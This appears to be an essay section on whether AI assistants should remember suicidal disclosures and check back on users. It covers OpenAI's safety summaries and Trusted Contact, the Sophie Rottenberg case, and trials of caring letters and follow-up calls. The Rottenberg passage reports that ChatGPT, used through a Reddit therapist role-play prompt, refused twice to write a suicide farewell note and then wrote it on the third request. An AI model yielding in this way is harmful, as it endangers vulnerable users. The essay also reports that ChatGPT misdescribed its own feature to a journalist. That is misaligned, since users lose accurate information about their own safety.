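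This is hard to settle because nobody has agreed what kind of setting a chat with an AI assistant is. Doctors and patients have long-standing shared expectations, but Ana uses the same chat window for crises and cover letters. A question about Tuesday will shock her if she thinks of the chat as a diary, but silence may seem stranger if she thinks of it as something like a colleague. Samaritans ran into trouble over such expectations with its Radar app, which scanned public tweets (discussed later). For its support plans, Samaritans avoids some of the guesswork by asking for consent before it stores additional information.

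### A company that gains from being used

On the other Friday, when Ana stays away, a message asking how she is would also bring her back to the app. The company gains from her return whether or not she needed the message.

Follow-up messages could go wrong even if nobody at the company is cynical. Staff might test several versions of a message and keep the one that most people answer, which selects for bringing users back rather than for helping them. They might also start sending it to people who merely seem lonely, as well as to those who have disclosed suicidal thoughts. Both changes would look caring while increasing use.

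Crisis lines have a reason to limit contact, because every extra call takes up a volunteer or a paid counsellor. The 988 Lifeline limits follow-up for frequent callers, and Samaritans monitors the number of contacts automatically and restricts some callers. An AI company that charges for subscriptions has no such reason to discourage someone who comes back every night.

Some users already distrust companies' motives. Participants in the interviews by Yoo and colleagues expected large companies to use or sell their data for profit. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking reported somewhat more reliance on AI, although this correlation can't show that the encouragement caused the reliance (a later section covers dependence).

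But a company can also stay silent out of self-interest. If it keeps no note and never asks, it avoids complaints about intrusive messages, and perhaps awkward questions about what it knew. So we can't tell from the company's incentives which policy is better for Ana.

Asking for Ana's consent on Tuesday and capping the number of messages, as crisis lines do, would also take some of the decision away from the company. The message could include a helpline number she can see without opening the app, and the company could leave any resulting use out of its targets. Therapists who charge by the session also gain when a client keeps coming, but few people conclude from this that a therapist should never ring a client in danger.

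Therapists, though, answer to licensing bodies. Unless an AI company lets outsiders check how it chooses whom to message and what it does with the results, users have to take its word that it follows these rules. This seems a good reason to be wary of outreach. It is a much weaker objection to following up when Ana returns, because she has already opened the app for her own reasons.

### What a check-in promises

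If the assistant asks Ana on Friday how she has been, she may reasonably expect it to ask again the following week. A friend who asked would be making a small commitment. The company may not be able to keep such a commitment, because it can replace the model, change how memory works or withdraw the product. Google's change to Gemini's chat history is a recent example. These are ordinary product decisions, but someone who had come to count on being asked might feel rejected when the assistant stopped asking.

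People who have nobody else have the most to lose. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They advise developers to state the limits of a system's memory and availability, and not to promise that it will always be there.

Services staffed by humans let people down in this way too. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, reported that Samaritans can restrict frequent callers for up to 30 days, and quoted one caller who said she would never ring again.

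Waiting to be asked also doesn't prevent people from relying on a service. In *Callers' experiences of contacting a national suicide prevention helpline*, Coveney, Pollock and colleagues (2012) received 1,309 responses from Samaritans callers and found that regular, ongoing use was common, although the charity aims to provide a crisis service. Ana could come to depend on her late-night chats even if the assistant never mentioned an earlier one. If the company then withdrew the product, it would let her down even though it had never checked on her.

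An assistant could also promise a much smaller check-in and, like a crisis line, set the limit in advance. It could tell Ana that it will ask once, the next time she opens the app within two weeks, and then leave it to her to raise the subject. The company could keep that promise through most product changes by completing the follow-ups already agreed before switching the feature off. If it can't guarantee even this much, it shouldn't offer, because someone who has agreed to a message on Friday and gets nothing can't tell whether the software failed or someone decided she no longer mattered.

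## The case for narrow memory and follow-up by people

Someone could accept that Ana may still be in danger on Friday and also think that a company with a motive to bring her back to its app shouldn't write to her. On this middle view, the assistant saves only what is relevant to serious danger and uses it only when she opens the app herself. If anyone contacts her before then, it should be a person.

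A narrow note can't affect Ana's career advice the way a general profile might, and an assistant that never messages first can't use concern to get people to use it more. Ana's sister can also come round and sit with her, which no product can do, and she will still be Ana's sister after the company replaces the model.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries and Trusted Contact, two ChatGPT features that together come close to putting this view into practice. Trusted Contact lets adults name a person OpenAI may alert.

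### Safety summaries

Some requests look harmless until you know what the person said last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason for safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not abuse or eating disorders. An OpenAI model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

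OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but has not published how long that is. The note about Ana's very bad night on Tuesday would be gone by Friday if the limit is two days, but the company could still have it months later if the limit is a year.

To test the feature, OpenAI simulated high-risk cases and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively.

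OpenAI published no baselines, so these numbers don't show how often the updated model succeeds. A rise from 20% to 28% and a rise from 70% to 97% are both improvements of about 39%, but after the first, the model would still fail most of the time. The earlier success rate for suicide and self-harm can't have been above 72%, because a 39% improvement would then take it past 100%. So before the update, the model must have failed at least 28% of these tests. OpenAI chose hard cases, so failures were probably rarer in ordinary use.

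The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, averaged over more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters more for Ana. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries have trivial errors, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the spread of scores, and its announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a summary.

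In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the feature doesn't seem to make ChatGPT worse for ordinary use. But its scope could grow. OpenAI said it might try similar methods for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI has since previewed a system that looks for cyberattacks across business customers' conversations. That system does not cover consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

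An assistant with a safety summary probably won't ask Ana how she is. A request for help with a cover letter raises no safety concern, so ChatGPT shouldn't use the summary. If she asks something that would be innocent from most people but worrying from her, ChatGPT should become more careful. According to OpenAI, this means calming the conversation, withholding details or steering her towards something safer. OpenAI also mentions guiding people towards support, but none of the published tests measures whether ChatGPT asks how someone has been since an earlier disclosure.

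So this memory makes ChatGPT warier of Ana's requests without making it check on her. If all she notices after Tuesday is that it refuses her more often, she may conclude that telling it was a mistake. The middle view doesn't require memory to work this way. ChatGPT could ask her on Friday, in one sentence, how she has been. It would need no more information for that than for a refusal, and OpenAI could train it to ask. OpenAI would have to accept the risk that she is sharing her screen or doesn't want to be asked.

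### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact extends an alert that OpenAI first built for parents. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive a notification when ChatGPT's systems detect signs of acute distress. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* traces that alert to protections for minors introduced in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which rejects their accusations.

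Around that time, ChatGPT gave adults who disclosed suicidal thoughts a helpline number. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes human review for people who were planning to harm others, but not for people who were suicidal. The company also did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

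If Ana had set up Trusted Contact in the spring, she would have opened the settings and entered her sister's full name, email address and ideally a phone number. OpenAI allows one contact per account and suggests choosing someone the user knows well and can usually reach. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Her sister would then have received an invitation explaining the role, and the feature would have started working only if she accepted within a week. If she declined, Ana could have asked someone else.

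On Tuesday night, automated monitoring flags what Ana types. (A later section covers how accurate such detection is.) OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens next. ChatGPT tells Ana that OpenAI may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself, and suggests how to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they see a serious safety concern, her sister gets an email, a text or a notification in the app.

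The notification gives Ana's sister the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and encourages her to check in. It links to expert advice on having that conversation. It leaves out what Ana wrote, which protects Ana's privacy but means her sister can't tell a passing thought from a plan and may have to ask Ana directly.

Warning Ana first is good design because she may call her sister before OpenAI does anything, which is the best outcome the feature could have. But she can also remove her sister as a contact at any time, presumably even right after reading the warning.

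Telling a friend about a bad night within an hour is quick, but an hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is neither an emergency service nor a crisis response system. Ana also chooses whether to use it, whereas the rule in China makes notifying an emergency contact a duty (covered in the section on consent and law).

Human review should reduce false alarms, but reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. Roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them had a trusted contact, and each triggered one review, the team would have about 70 cases an hour, day and night. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages,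 though this may not be the group that handles Trusted Contact.

### Uptake and testing

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people have named a contact. The company told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures for sign-ups or alerts.

Adoption of Trusted Contact may not be high. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, nor her editor nor several other users she asked in September had heard about the feature from ChatGPT. A colleague then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it. When asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that the user was thinking of another app, then corrected itself when Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI said that the feature doesn't yet work in voice chats and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal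 thoughts.

The middle of a crisis is a poor time to sign up, because the contact has a week to accept and the user may have no working contact that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everybody before an emergency. In focus groups run by Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention non-profit, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

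An outside test of the parental alerts had worrying results. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for children, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers on 18 August 2026. The launch also added parental notifications about eating disorders. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

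The institute infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated conversation history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI may have a reason for this, since waiting for a pattern would spare parents some false alarms. But the alerts would miss a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts once, on a new account. An alert doesn't in principle need memory of earlier conversations, but this one seems to need weeks of them.

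ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the cases where the Youth AI Safety Institute thought it should have referred the teenager to crisis help. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, and says it has full control over what it publishes. Its tests used teenagers' accounts, so they don't show how Trusted Contact performs for adults. But OpenAI says Trusted Contact builds on the parental alerts, so the same test is worth running on it.

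OpenAI may publish more data. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in the autumn. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also plans a Community Safety Report for 2027. The 2027 report would be an obvious place to publish how many alerts OpenAI sends and how often reviewers meet the one-hour target.

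### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was a public health policy analyst who left her job in Washington in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She was sleeping badly and felt anxious, and by Thanksgiving she was talking about depression. Her parents helped her find a therapist and doctors. In early February 2025, she died by suicide at 29.

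Months later, Rottenberg's best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Much of it was ordinary, such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also used a prompt from Reddit that made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts. Her real therapist did not know about them, and as far as her family is aware, she told nobody else.

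ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a list of steps that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. Scripps News reported that she had instructed ChatGPT in her prompt to keep everything private and not refer her elsewhere, and that it seemed to comply. It complied only in part, since the log that NPR read contains referrals. ChatGPT also refused twice to write a farewell note to her parents, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Safety summaries might make that kind of lapse less likely, but they would not have alerted anyone to what she was going through.

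Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the chatbot made it easier for her daughter not to tell people. She told NPR that without it, more of what Sophie was going through would probably have come out in her relationships, and Sophie might be alive. Reiley was more tentative in autumn 2025, when she told Scripps News that the family can't know whether Sophie would otherwise have confided in a person. Nobody can know that, and no suicide has a single cause. Reiley also complains more generally that chatbots lack "beneficial friction". A person you confide in reacts and sometimes disagrees, but she thinks ChatGPT went along with whatever Sophie said.

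One response to a case like this is to require AI companies to report danger. Axios pointed out that ChatGPT did not report that Rottenberg was a danger to herself, as a human therapist would have had to do. Dan Gerl, a lawyer, told Scripps News that this legal duty applies to licensed professionals and that AI platforms are not licensed.

But compulsory reporting could have stopped Rottenberg from disclosing anything to ChatGPT. She did not tell her therapist, who had a professional duty to act, and she had asked ChatGPT to keep things private. If it had warned her that it would report any talk of suicide, she might have told it nothing, and then nobody could have encouraged her to get help. As the previous section described, some people confide in a chatbot because it won't call anyone.

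This reply is strong but not conclusive. If Reiley is right that the chats replaced talking to people, losing the chats might have led her daughter to talk to someone else, or it might have left her with no outlet. We can't tell which from one case, and a reporting rule would apply to everyone.

Fear of being reported may not have been her main reason. Reiley now thinks her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling, because she had always been successful. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who founded Now Matters Now, read the log for NPR and saw the same shame. Whiteside would have first asked about the suicidal thoughts, including what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they started. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and helped her find a way to do it.

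A chatbot could ask those questions without reporting anybody. That would add some of the friction Reiley wants by making it harder to keep the conversation between the user and the machine.

### Chatbots as a bridge to people

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* develops this idea from the crisis survey in the previous section and from interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. It borrows a model of how people change their behaviour. In the contemplation stage, people know they have a problem but aren't ready to act. In the preparation stage they become more ready, and in the action stage they do something about the problem, such as talking to a friend or going to a therapist.

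On this account, telling people to call a helpline often fails because they are still contemplating whether to act, and it may even do harm. One participant became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. The researchers want chatbots to help people prepare to act instead, while also calming any intention to self-harm. The assistant might help Ana list the people in her life and work out who would be supportive, or let her practise what she would say to her sister. One advocate suggested asking users whether they have a person or place they can go to for support tomorrow.

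The survey gives some reason to think this can work. After the conversation they described, 60% of participants took a step that has good evidence behind it in human crisis care:

| What people did afterwards | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |

About 38% then turned to another person. One participant called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it got them through the night until they could ring their therapist.

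The survey had no comparison group, so 38% can't be read as the chatbot's success rate. Some of these people might have rung a friend sooner without a chatbot. Participants found the survey through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so they were probably more open to help than most. They recalled their most memorable experience, and 79% were satisfied with it. Anyone who had died could not take part, and few participants had been actively suicidal. The results show that people can talk to a chatbot before they talk to a person, but not that the chatbot made them more likely to do so.

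If the bridge argument is right, the most useful part of Trusted Contact may be the suggested opening lines, which Ana could use whether or not OpenAI sends an alert. Safety summaries would also have a kinder purpose. If Ana practised what to say to her sister on Tuesday, the obvious thing for the assistant to ask on Friday is whether they talked.

### People with nobody to name

The middle view works best for someone with a sister like Ana's. It offers much less to people who have nobody to name as a contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, four in ten participants had nobody they trusted to talk to.

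Others have someone to turn to, but that person is part of the problem. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 40% of participants had turned to AI because of a painful situation with another person. One participant's only support was a boyfriend, and the problem was with him. Alerting him that night could have made things worse.

Other people could name a friend but won't. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Asking them to name a contact means asking them to impose on somebody in advance. Lockman doubts that a bot can get them past this, though she still sees the feature as another chance for human support. Wilcox told NPR that the friend might not accept the invitation, which could add to the user's distress, and that anyone can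 avoid an alert by using a different account. Rottenberg, who wanted her chats kept private, might well never have set up the feature.

For all these people, any human follow-up has to come from strangers. Wilcox would like AI companies to work with services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. A simpler version would copy what crisis lines already do. On Tuesday night, the assistant could ask Ana whether a crisis centre may ring her in the next day or two, and pass on her number only if she says yes. Ana wouldn't need to have a sister or use a settings page, and the company would never have to message her itself.

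Crisis centres would have to find people to make those calls, and most centre leaders already say they are short of staff. Many users would also refuse the calls, since people often open the app to avoid talking to other people. If Ana refuses and has nobody to name, under the middle view she has only a helpline number and whatever the assistant says when she comes back. That makes it hard to defend a version in which the assistant remembers what happened on Tuesday but doesn't ask her about it.

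## Does renewed contact prevent suicidal behaviour?

The case for checking back depends on the assumption that contacting someone after a crisis helps them. So does the middle view, in which people would make most of the contact. Psychiatrists and crisis services have been testing this assumption since about 1970 with letters, postcards, phone calls and text messages, and the results are more modest than the idea's reputation suggests. Intensive help after a suicide attempt probably prevents some further attempts. Short messages may prevent a few, but the trial results conflict, and it is unclear whether the messages save lives.

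### The San Francisco letters

A caring contact is a brief message of concern, sent after a crisis, that asks nothing of the recipient. The University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* traces the idea to the experience of Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist who served overseas in the Second World War and remembered how much letters had helped him, even from people he hardly knew.

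Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team identified 3,005 people who were depressed or suicidal when they entered one of nine psychiatric inpatient units in San Francisco. A researcher interviewed each of them for two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, the team checked who was in treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reports on 843 people who had declined treatment or dropped out. The team randomly chose 389 of them to receive letters and did not contact the other 454 again.

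The researcher who had interviewed the patient sent the letters monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for four more years, 24 in all. Each was individually typed, with new wording, and included a response to anything the patient had written back. One example said "we hope things are going well for you" and added that the staff would be glad to get a note if the patient felt like sending one. The letters didn't ask how the patient was feeling or suggest an appointment.

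The running totals of suicides were as follows:

| Years since discharge | Letters (389 people) | No letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 5 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 10 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 15 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, the suicide rate among people who got letters was about half the rate among those who didn't. This is the most famous result in the field, but it is fragile because it rests on a difference of about seven deaths. Seven of the 389 people who got letters died by suicide in those two years, compared with about 14 expected at the comparison group's rate. Motto and Bostrom report a p-value of 0.043 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Over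 the full five years, the difference was not statistically significant.

The letter group's cumulative suicide rate was lower than the comparison group's at the end of each of the first five years. The abstract describes this as a lower rate in all five years, but in the fifth year, four people who had been getting letters died by suicide and nobody in the comparison group did. The cumulative rates converged in year 14.

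Motto and Bostrom suspect that the benefit faded because the letters became less frequent and then stopped. That fits the timing, since the gap opened while letters were most frequent. The letters may also have helped some people through the most dangerous period without changing their risk ten years later, which would still make them worth sending. Or the early gap may have been partly luck. We can't tell which explanation is right from one trial of this size.

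The patients in the study who accepted treatment had a higher suicide rate over five years (6.2%) than either group that declined it, probably because they were more severely ill. Anyone who compared these groups without randomising might have concluded that treatment was dangerous. The study also had a group of 223 people who either died within the first 30 days, couldn't be found or didn't answer the team's questions. The letters never reached this group, and its five-year suicide rate was 15.7%, the highest in the study.

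### Postcards, phone calls and texts

Most later trials enrolled people whom a hospital had just treated for self-harm or a suicide attempt, and counted how many did it again. Inagaki, Kawashima and colleagues (2019), in *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts*, collected the raw numbers. These are the trials of light contact, with results after about a year:

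| What people received | Repeated, with contact | Repeated, without |
|---|---|---|
| Postcards (Carter, Australia) | 57 of 378 (15%) | 68 of 394 (17%) |
| Postcards (Beautrais) | 39 of 153 (25%) | 49 of 174 (28%) |
| Postcards (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Iran) | 31 of 1,043 (3%) | 55 of 1,070 (5%) |
| One call after a month (Vaiva) | 24 of 147 (16%) | 59 of 312 (19%) |
| One call after three months (Vaiva) | 20 of 146 (14%) | 59 of 312 (19%) |
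| Calls after four and eight months (Cedereke) | 14 of 83 (17%) | 15 of 89 (17%) |
| Leaflet, two calls and six letters (Kapur, Manchester) | 11 of 33 (33%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

Most of the differences favour contact, but they are small. Only the Iranian trial, by far the largest, found a difference that chance would rarely produce. It remained after two years, at 6% in the postcard group against 9% in the other group. But by then eight people in the postcard group had died by suicide, against four in the other group. There were far too few deaths to suggest that postcards do harm, but the trial doesn't show that postcards prevent deaths either.

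In the Australian trial, the postcards hardly changed how many people harmed themselves again, but they may have reduced how often people did so. The postcard group had 101 repeat episodes in the first year, against 192 in the other group, and the ratio was similar after five years (252 against 484). Perhaps postcards help people who harm themselves often to do it less. But a few patients with many episodes can greatly change the total, so it is weaker evidence than a count of people.

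In the Manchester pilot, people who were contacted harmed themselves again more often than those in the comparison group. They received more kinds of contact than people in the other trials. The pilot included only 65 people, so the difference may well be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a kind message is harmless.

The most striking result on deaths comes from a World Health Organization trial in five low- and middle-income countries. After a suicide attempt, one group of patients had a one-hour information session and nine follow-up contacts, and a second group did not. Of the people researchers traced, 2 of 872 in the first group had died by suicide, compared with 18 of 827 in the second. Repeat attempts were about as common in both groups, at 66 of 863 people in the first and 60 of 800 in the second.

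It is odd that suicides fell by nine-tenths while attempts didn't fall at all. The contact group had fewer deaths in total (11 against 22) but more deaths attributed to causes other than suicide (nine against four). Some suicides in the contact group may have been misclassified, although even the gap in total deaths is large. A later review rated the trial at high risk of bias. The result might be real, but none of the other trials here comes close to reproducing it.

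Text messages have a mixed record too. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Jobes and Chalker, 2019) summarises a trial with suicidal US military personnel. Over 12 months, people who received caring texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts and made fewer attempts. But the groups did not differ in current suicidal thoughts or in how often suicide risk led to hospital care or medical evacuation. Because only some of these related outcomes improved, it is more plausible that the improvements were due to chance.

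*Caring Contacts to Reduce Psychiatric Morbidity Following Hospitalization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Holman, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller trial in Toronto that tested the effect of the caring words themselves. The researchers sent 100 discharged patients three messages, nearly all by email, on days 4, 21 and 56. Every message contained emergency resources and a link to a symptom questionnaire, but only half the patients also got words of hope and support. Both groups felt worse after leaving hospital, with no significant difference between them. Suicidal thoughts rose a little less by day 4 among patients who got the supportive words, but the pilot was too small to establish an effect. Because the comparison group also got messages, the trial doesn't show what happens to people who get none.

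*Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a review from June 2026, reports that a trial of Contact+Connect, a programme for men, found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts.

### What the meta-analyses combine

A meta-analysis pools trials to estimate an effect more precisely than any single trial can. The meta-analysis most favourable to follow-up, by Inagaki and colleagues, pooled two trials with 984 patients. In those trials, active contact after emergency care cut the risk of a repeat attempt within six months by about half (relative risk 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.76).

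Most of the evidence for this halved risk concerns intensive case management, which involves much more than a follow-up message. Of the 984 patients, 845 came from a single Japanese trial of this approach, ACTION-J. Case managers met patients in the emergency department and kept in touch after they went home. They encouraged patients to stay in treatment, made appointments with psychiatrists and family doctors, and put them in touch with social services and support organisations. They also adjusted this support to each patient's needs. The other trial, from Iran, had 139 patients and tested seven phone calls from a psychiatric resident. Five patients attempted suicide again, one who got the calls and four who did not.

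ACTION-J offers encouraging evidence that people can help each other after a crisis, especially early on. Three months after the first attempt, seven of 430 patients with a case manager had attempted suicide again, against 32 of 440 without one. By 18 months the gap had narrowed considerably, to 55 of 380 with a case manager and 71 of 385 without. Suicides over the whole study were nearly equal, at 27 and 30. The benefit seems to have come from a person who spent weeks arranging things, and an assistant that asks Ana on Friday how she has been would do very little of that.

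At 12 months, Inagaki and colleagues pooled 11 trials with 6,859 people. The risk of a repeat attempt was 14% lower with contact, but the confidence interval ran from 27% lower to 2% higher, so there may have been no effect. The result became statistically significant when they excluded a trial by Hatcher and colleagues, in which more than half of the people assigned to the programme never agreed to receive it. Including those people probably diluted the effect. But estimating the effect of offering follow-up requires counting people who decline it, as some of Ana's fellow users surely would.

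*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), the newest large review, covers 36 trials in adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 trials that could be pooled for repeat attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the extra help (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15 in 100 people would try again without the extra help, about 11 in 100 would with it. Suicidal thoughts also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect that shrank over time. The evidence was too limited to show an effect either way on self-harm or on getting people into mental health care.

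Even the main result is probably right, but not settled. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Homan and colleagues used a standard method to add estimates for trials that might be missing, the reduction in odds fell to 16% and was no longer statistically significant. But they point out that the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and their other tests found little sign of missing trials.

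For Ana, the bigger problem is that only 11 of the 36 trials in the average tested remote contact, such as calls and postcards. Seventeen tested brief psychotherapy, typically about five sessions of 80 minutes each. Homan and colleagues give no separate pooled result for the remote-contact trials, but their list of individual trials marks seven of the 11 as not effective. One of the seven, a trial with 987 patients, tested the scheme described in *ALGOS*. In that scheme, a psychologist rang people with earlier attempts 10 to 21 days after the latest one, and the centre sent postcards for five months to those who were struggling or not following their treatment plan.

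The review rates the intervention as effective in four studies, but together they are weak evidence that renewed contact prevents suicidal behaviour. In one, a call after one month worked but a call after three months didn't. Another tested coping cards, which are closer to a safety plan than to a message. A third is the Manchester pilot, and its rating as effective is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table above. The review also leaves out the Australian and Iranian postcard trials, presumably because it required evidence that people had intended to die.

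A 2023 meta-analysis by Skopp and colleagues is more useful here because it covers only caring contacts. According to later papers that cite it, people who received caring contacts were less likely to attempt suicide in the first year, but not over two years, and the findings on suicidal thoughts, deaths and hospital use were mixed. This is the best case for short messages, and a reasonable one, but the meta-analysis predates the largest study of them.

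### The Veterans Crisis Line study

That study is also the closest to Ana's situation, because its participants had contacted a crisis line and then hung up. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied 102,709 veterans who contacted the US Veterans Crisis Line between June 2020 and June 2021. People often wrongly describe it as a huge randomised trial in which caring letters failed.

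The researchers randomly assigned half the veterans to get cards signed by a clinician and half to get cards signed by a fellow veteran. Everyone was due to get nine cards over a year, eight at set intervals and one on Veterans Day. Each envelope also held a second card with the crisis line's number and details of mental health services. Within 12 months, 7.6% of the clinician's group and 7.4% of the veteran's group had attempted suicide, so who signed the cards made no detectable difference. The randomised comparison can't show whether the cards themselves prevented attempts, because both groups were due to get them.

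To find out whether the letters had any effect, Reger and colleagues had to look outside the trial. They compared 87,926 cases in which a veteran was sent letters with 139,576 in which a veteran was not, either because the call came before the programme began or because the caller hadn't given enough identifying information. The groups were not randomly assigned. Suicide attempts occurred at almost the same rate in both. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates, was 1.02 (interval 0.95 to 1.09), where 1 means no difference. If the groups were otherwise alike, the letters can't have reduced attempts by much more than 5%.

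But the two groups may not have been alike. The programme started a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, so most of the comparison calls came before the pandemic. Reger and colleagues had planned to correct for this by comparing how outcomes changed over time in each group, but that method requires the groups to have had parallel trends beforehand, and they didn't. They instead adjusted for age, health, earlier attempts and whether the call came after the pandemic began. Also, if letters prompt veterans to see a doctor, doctors will record attempts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which could hide a real benefit.

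Veterans who got the letters started outpatient mental health care at a higher rate (hazard ratio 1.19), and they also had more emergency visits and psychiatric admissions. Reger and colleagues suggest that outpatient visits may have uncovered more serious needs, but the same pattern could appear if the later callers, who got the letters, were in worse shape to begin with.

Before adjustment, veterans who got letters were less likely to use outpatient mental health care over the following year than those who didn't (70.9% against 75.1%). The letter group had also used less of this care to begin with, and letters were associated with greater use only after adjustment. Adjusting was appropriate, but because it reversed the direction of the result, the finding depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

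The misreporting probably started with the paper's abstract, which says in a single sentence that this was a randomised trial of 102,709 veterans and that caring letters were not associated with suicide attempts. The University of Washington, where the lead author works, then called the study a clinical trial and said the letters "had no impact" on attempts.

I still count the study as evidence against a large benefit from sending this kind of letter to veterans like these. Reger and colleagues think the effect may have been weaker because the veterans' letters came from a stranger, while the San Francisco patients' letters came from someone who had spent hours with them. They also plan to look at suicide deaths, but warn that suicide is so rare that even their study is too small to show much about them. Ordinary postcard trials, with a few hundred people in each group, therefore had no real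 chance of showing that the postcards saved lives.

### What callers say about follow-up calls

The main evidence for crisis lines' follow-up calls is *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues. The study gathered data on 550 callers whom 41 counsellors at six US centres had followed up. According to *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide*, a 2017 summary from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, 79.6% of the callers who agreed to take part in the evaluation said the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said the calls had kept them safe. None said the calls had made things worse.

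Most people who get a follow-up call would have survived without one, so these answers can't mean that four in five of these people would otherwise have died. In the Chinese hotline study described earlier, about one in six high-risk callers carried out a suicidal act within a year, and most of those acts would not have been fatal. When Gould and colleagues asked a different group of callers the same question about the original crisis call, 88.1% credited that call with stopping them, though they could answer "a little" as well as "a lot". People may well be right that a call helped them through a bad night, but they can't know what they would have done without it.

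This study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether callers would have improved without the calls. People who feel desperate often feel less desperate a few days later anyway, and they can easily credit whatever happened in between. Those who were angry about the calls or stopped answering were probably less likely to agree to an interview, and anyone who had died couldn't take part. For the later interviews about crisis calls, counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to pass on their details, and 269 refused. Of the 620 eligible people interviewers then tried to reach, 141 never answered.

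The summary also reports that people who got more calls were more likely to say that the calls had helped. More calls may have helped more, but people who find the calls helpful are also more likely to keep answering them.

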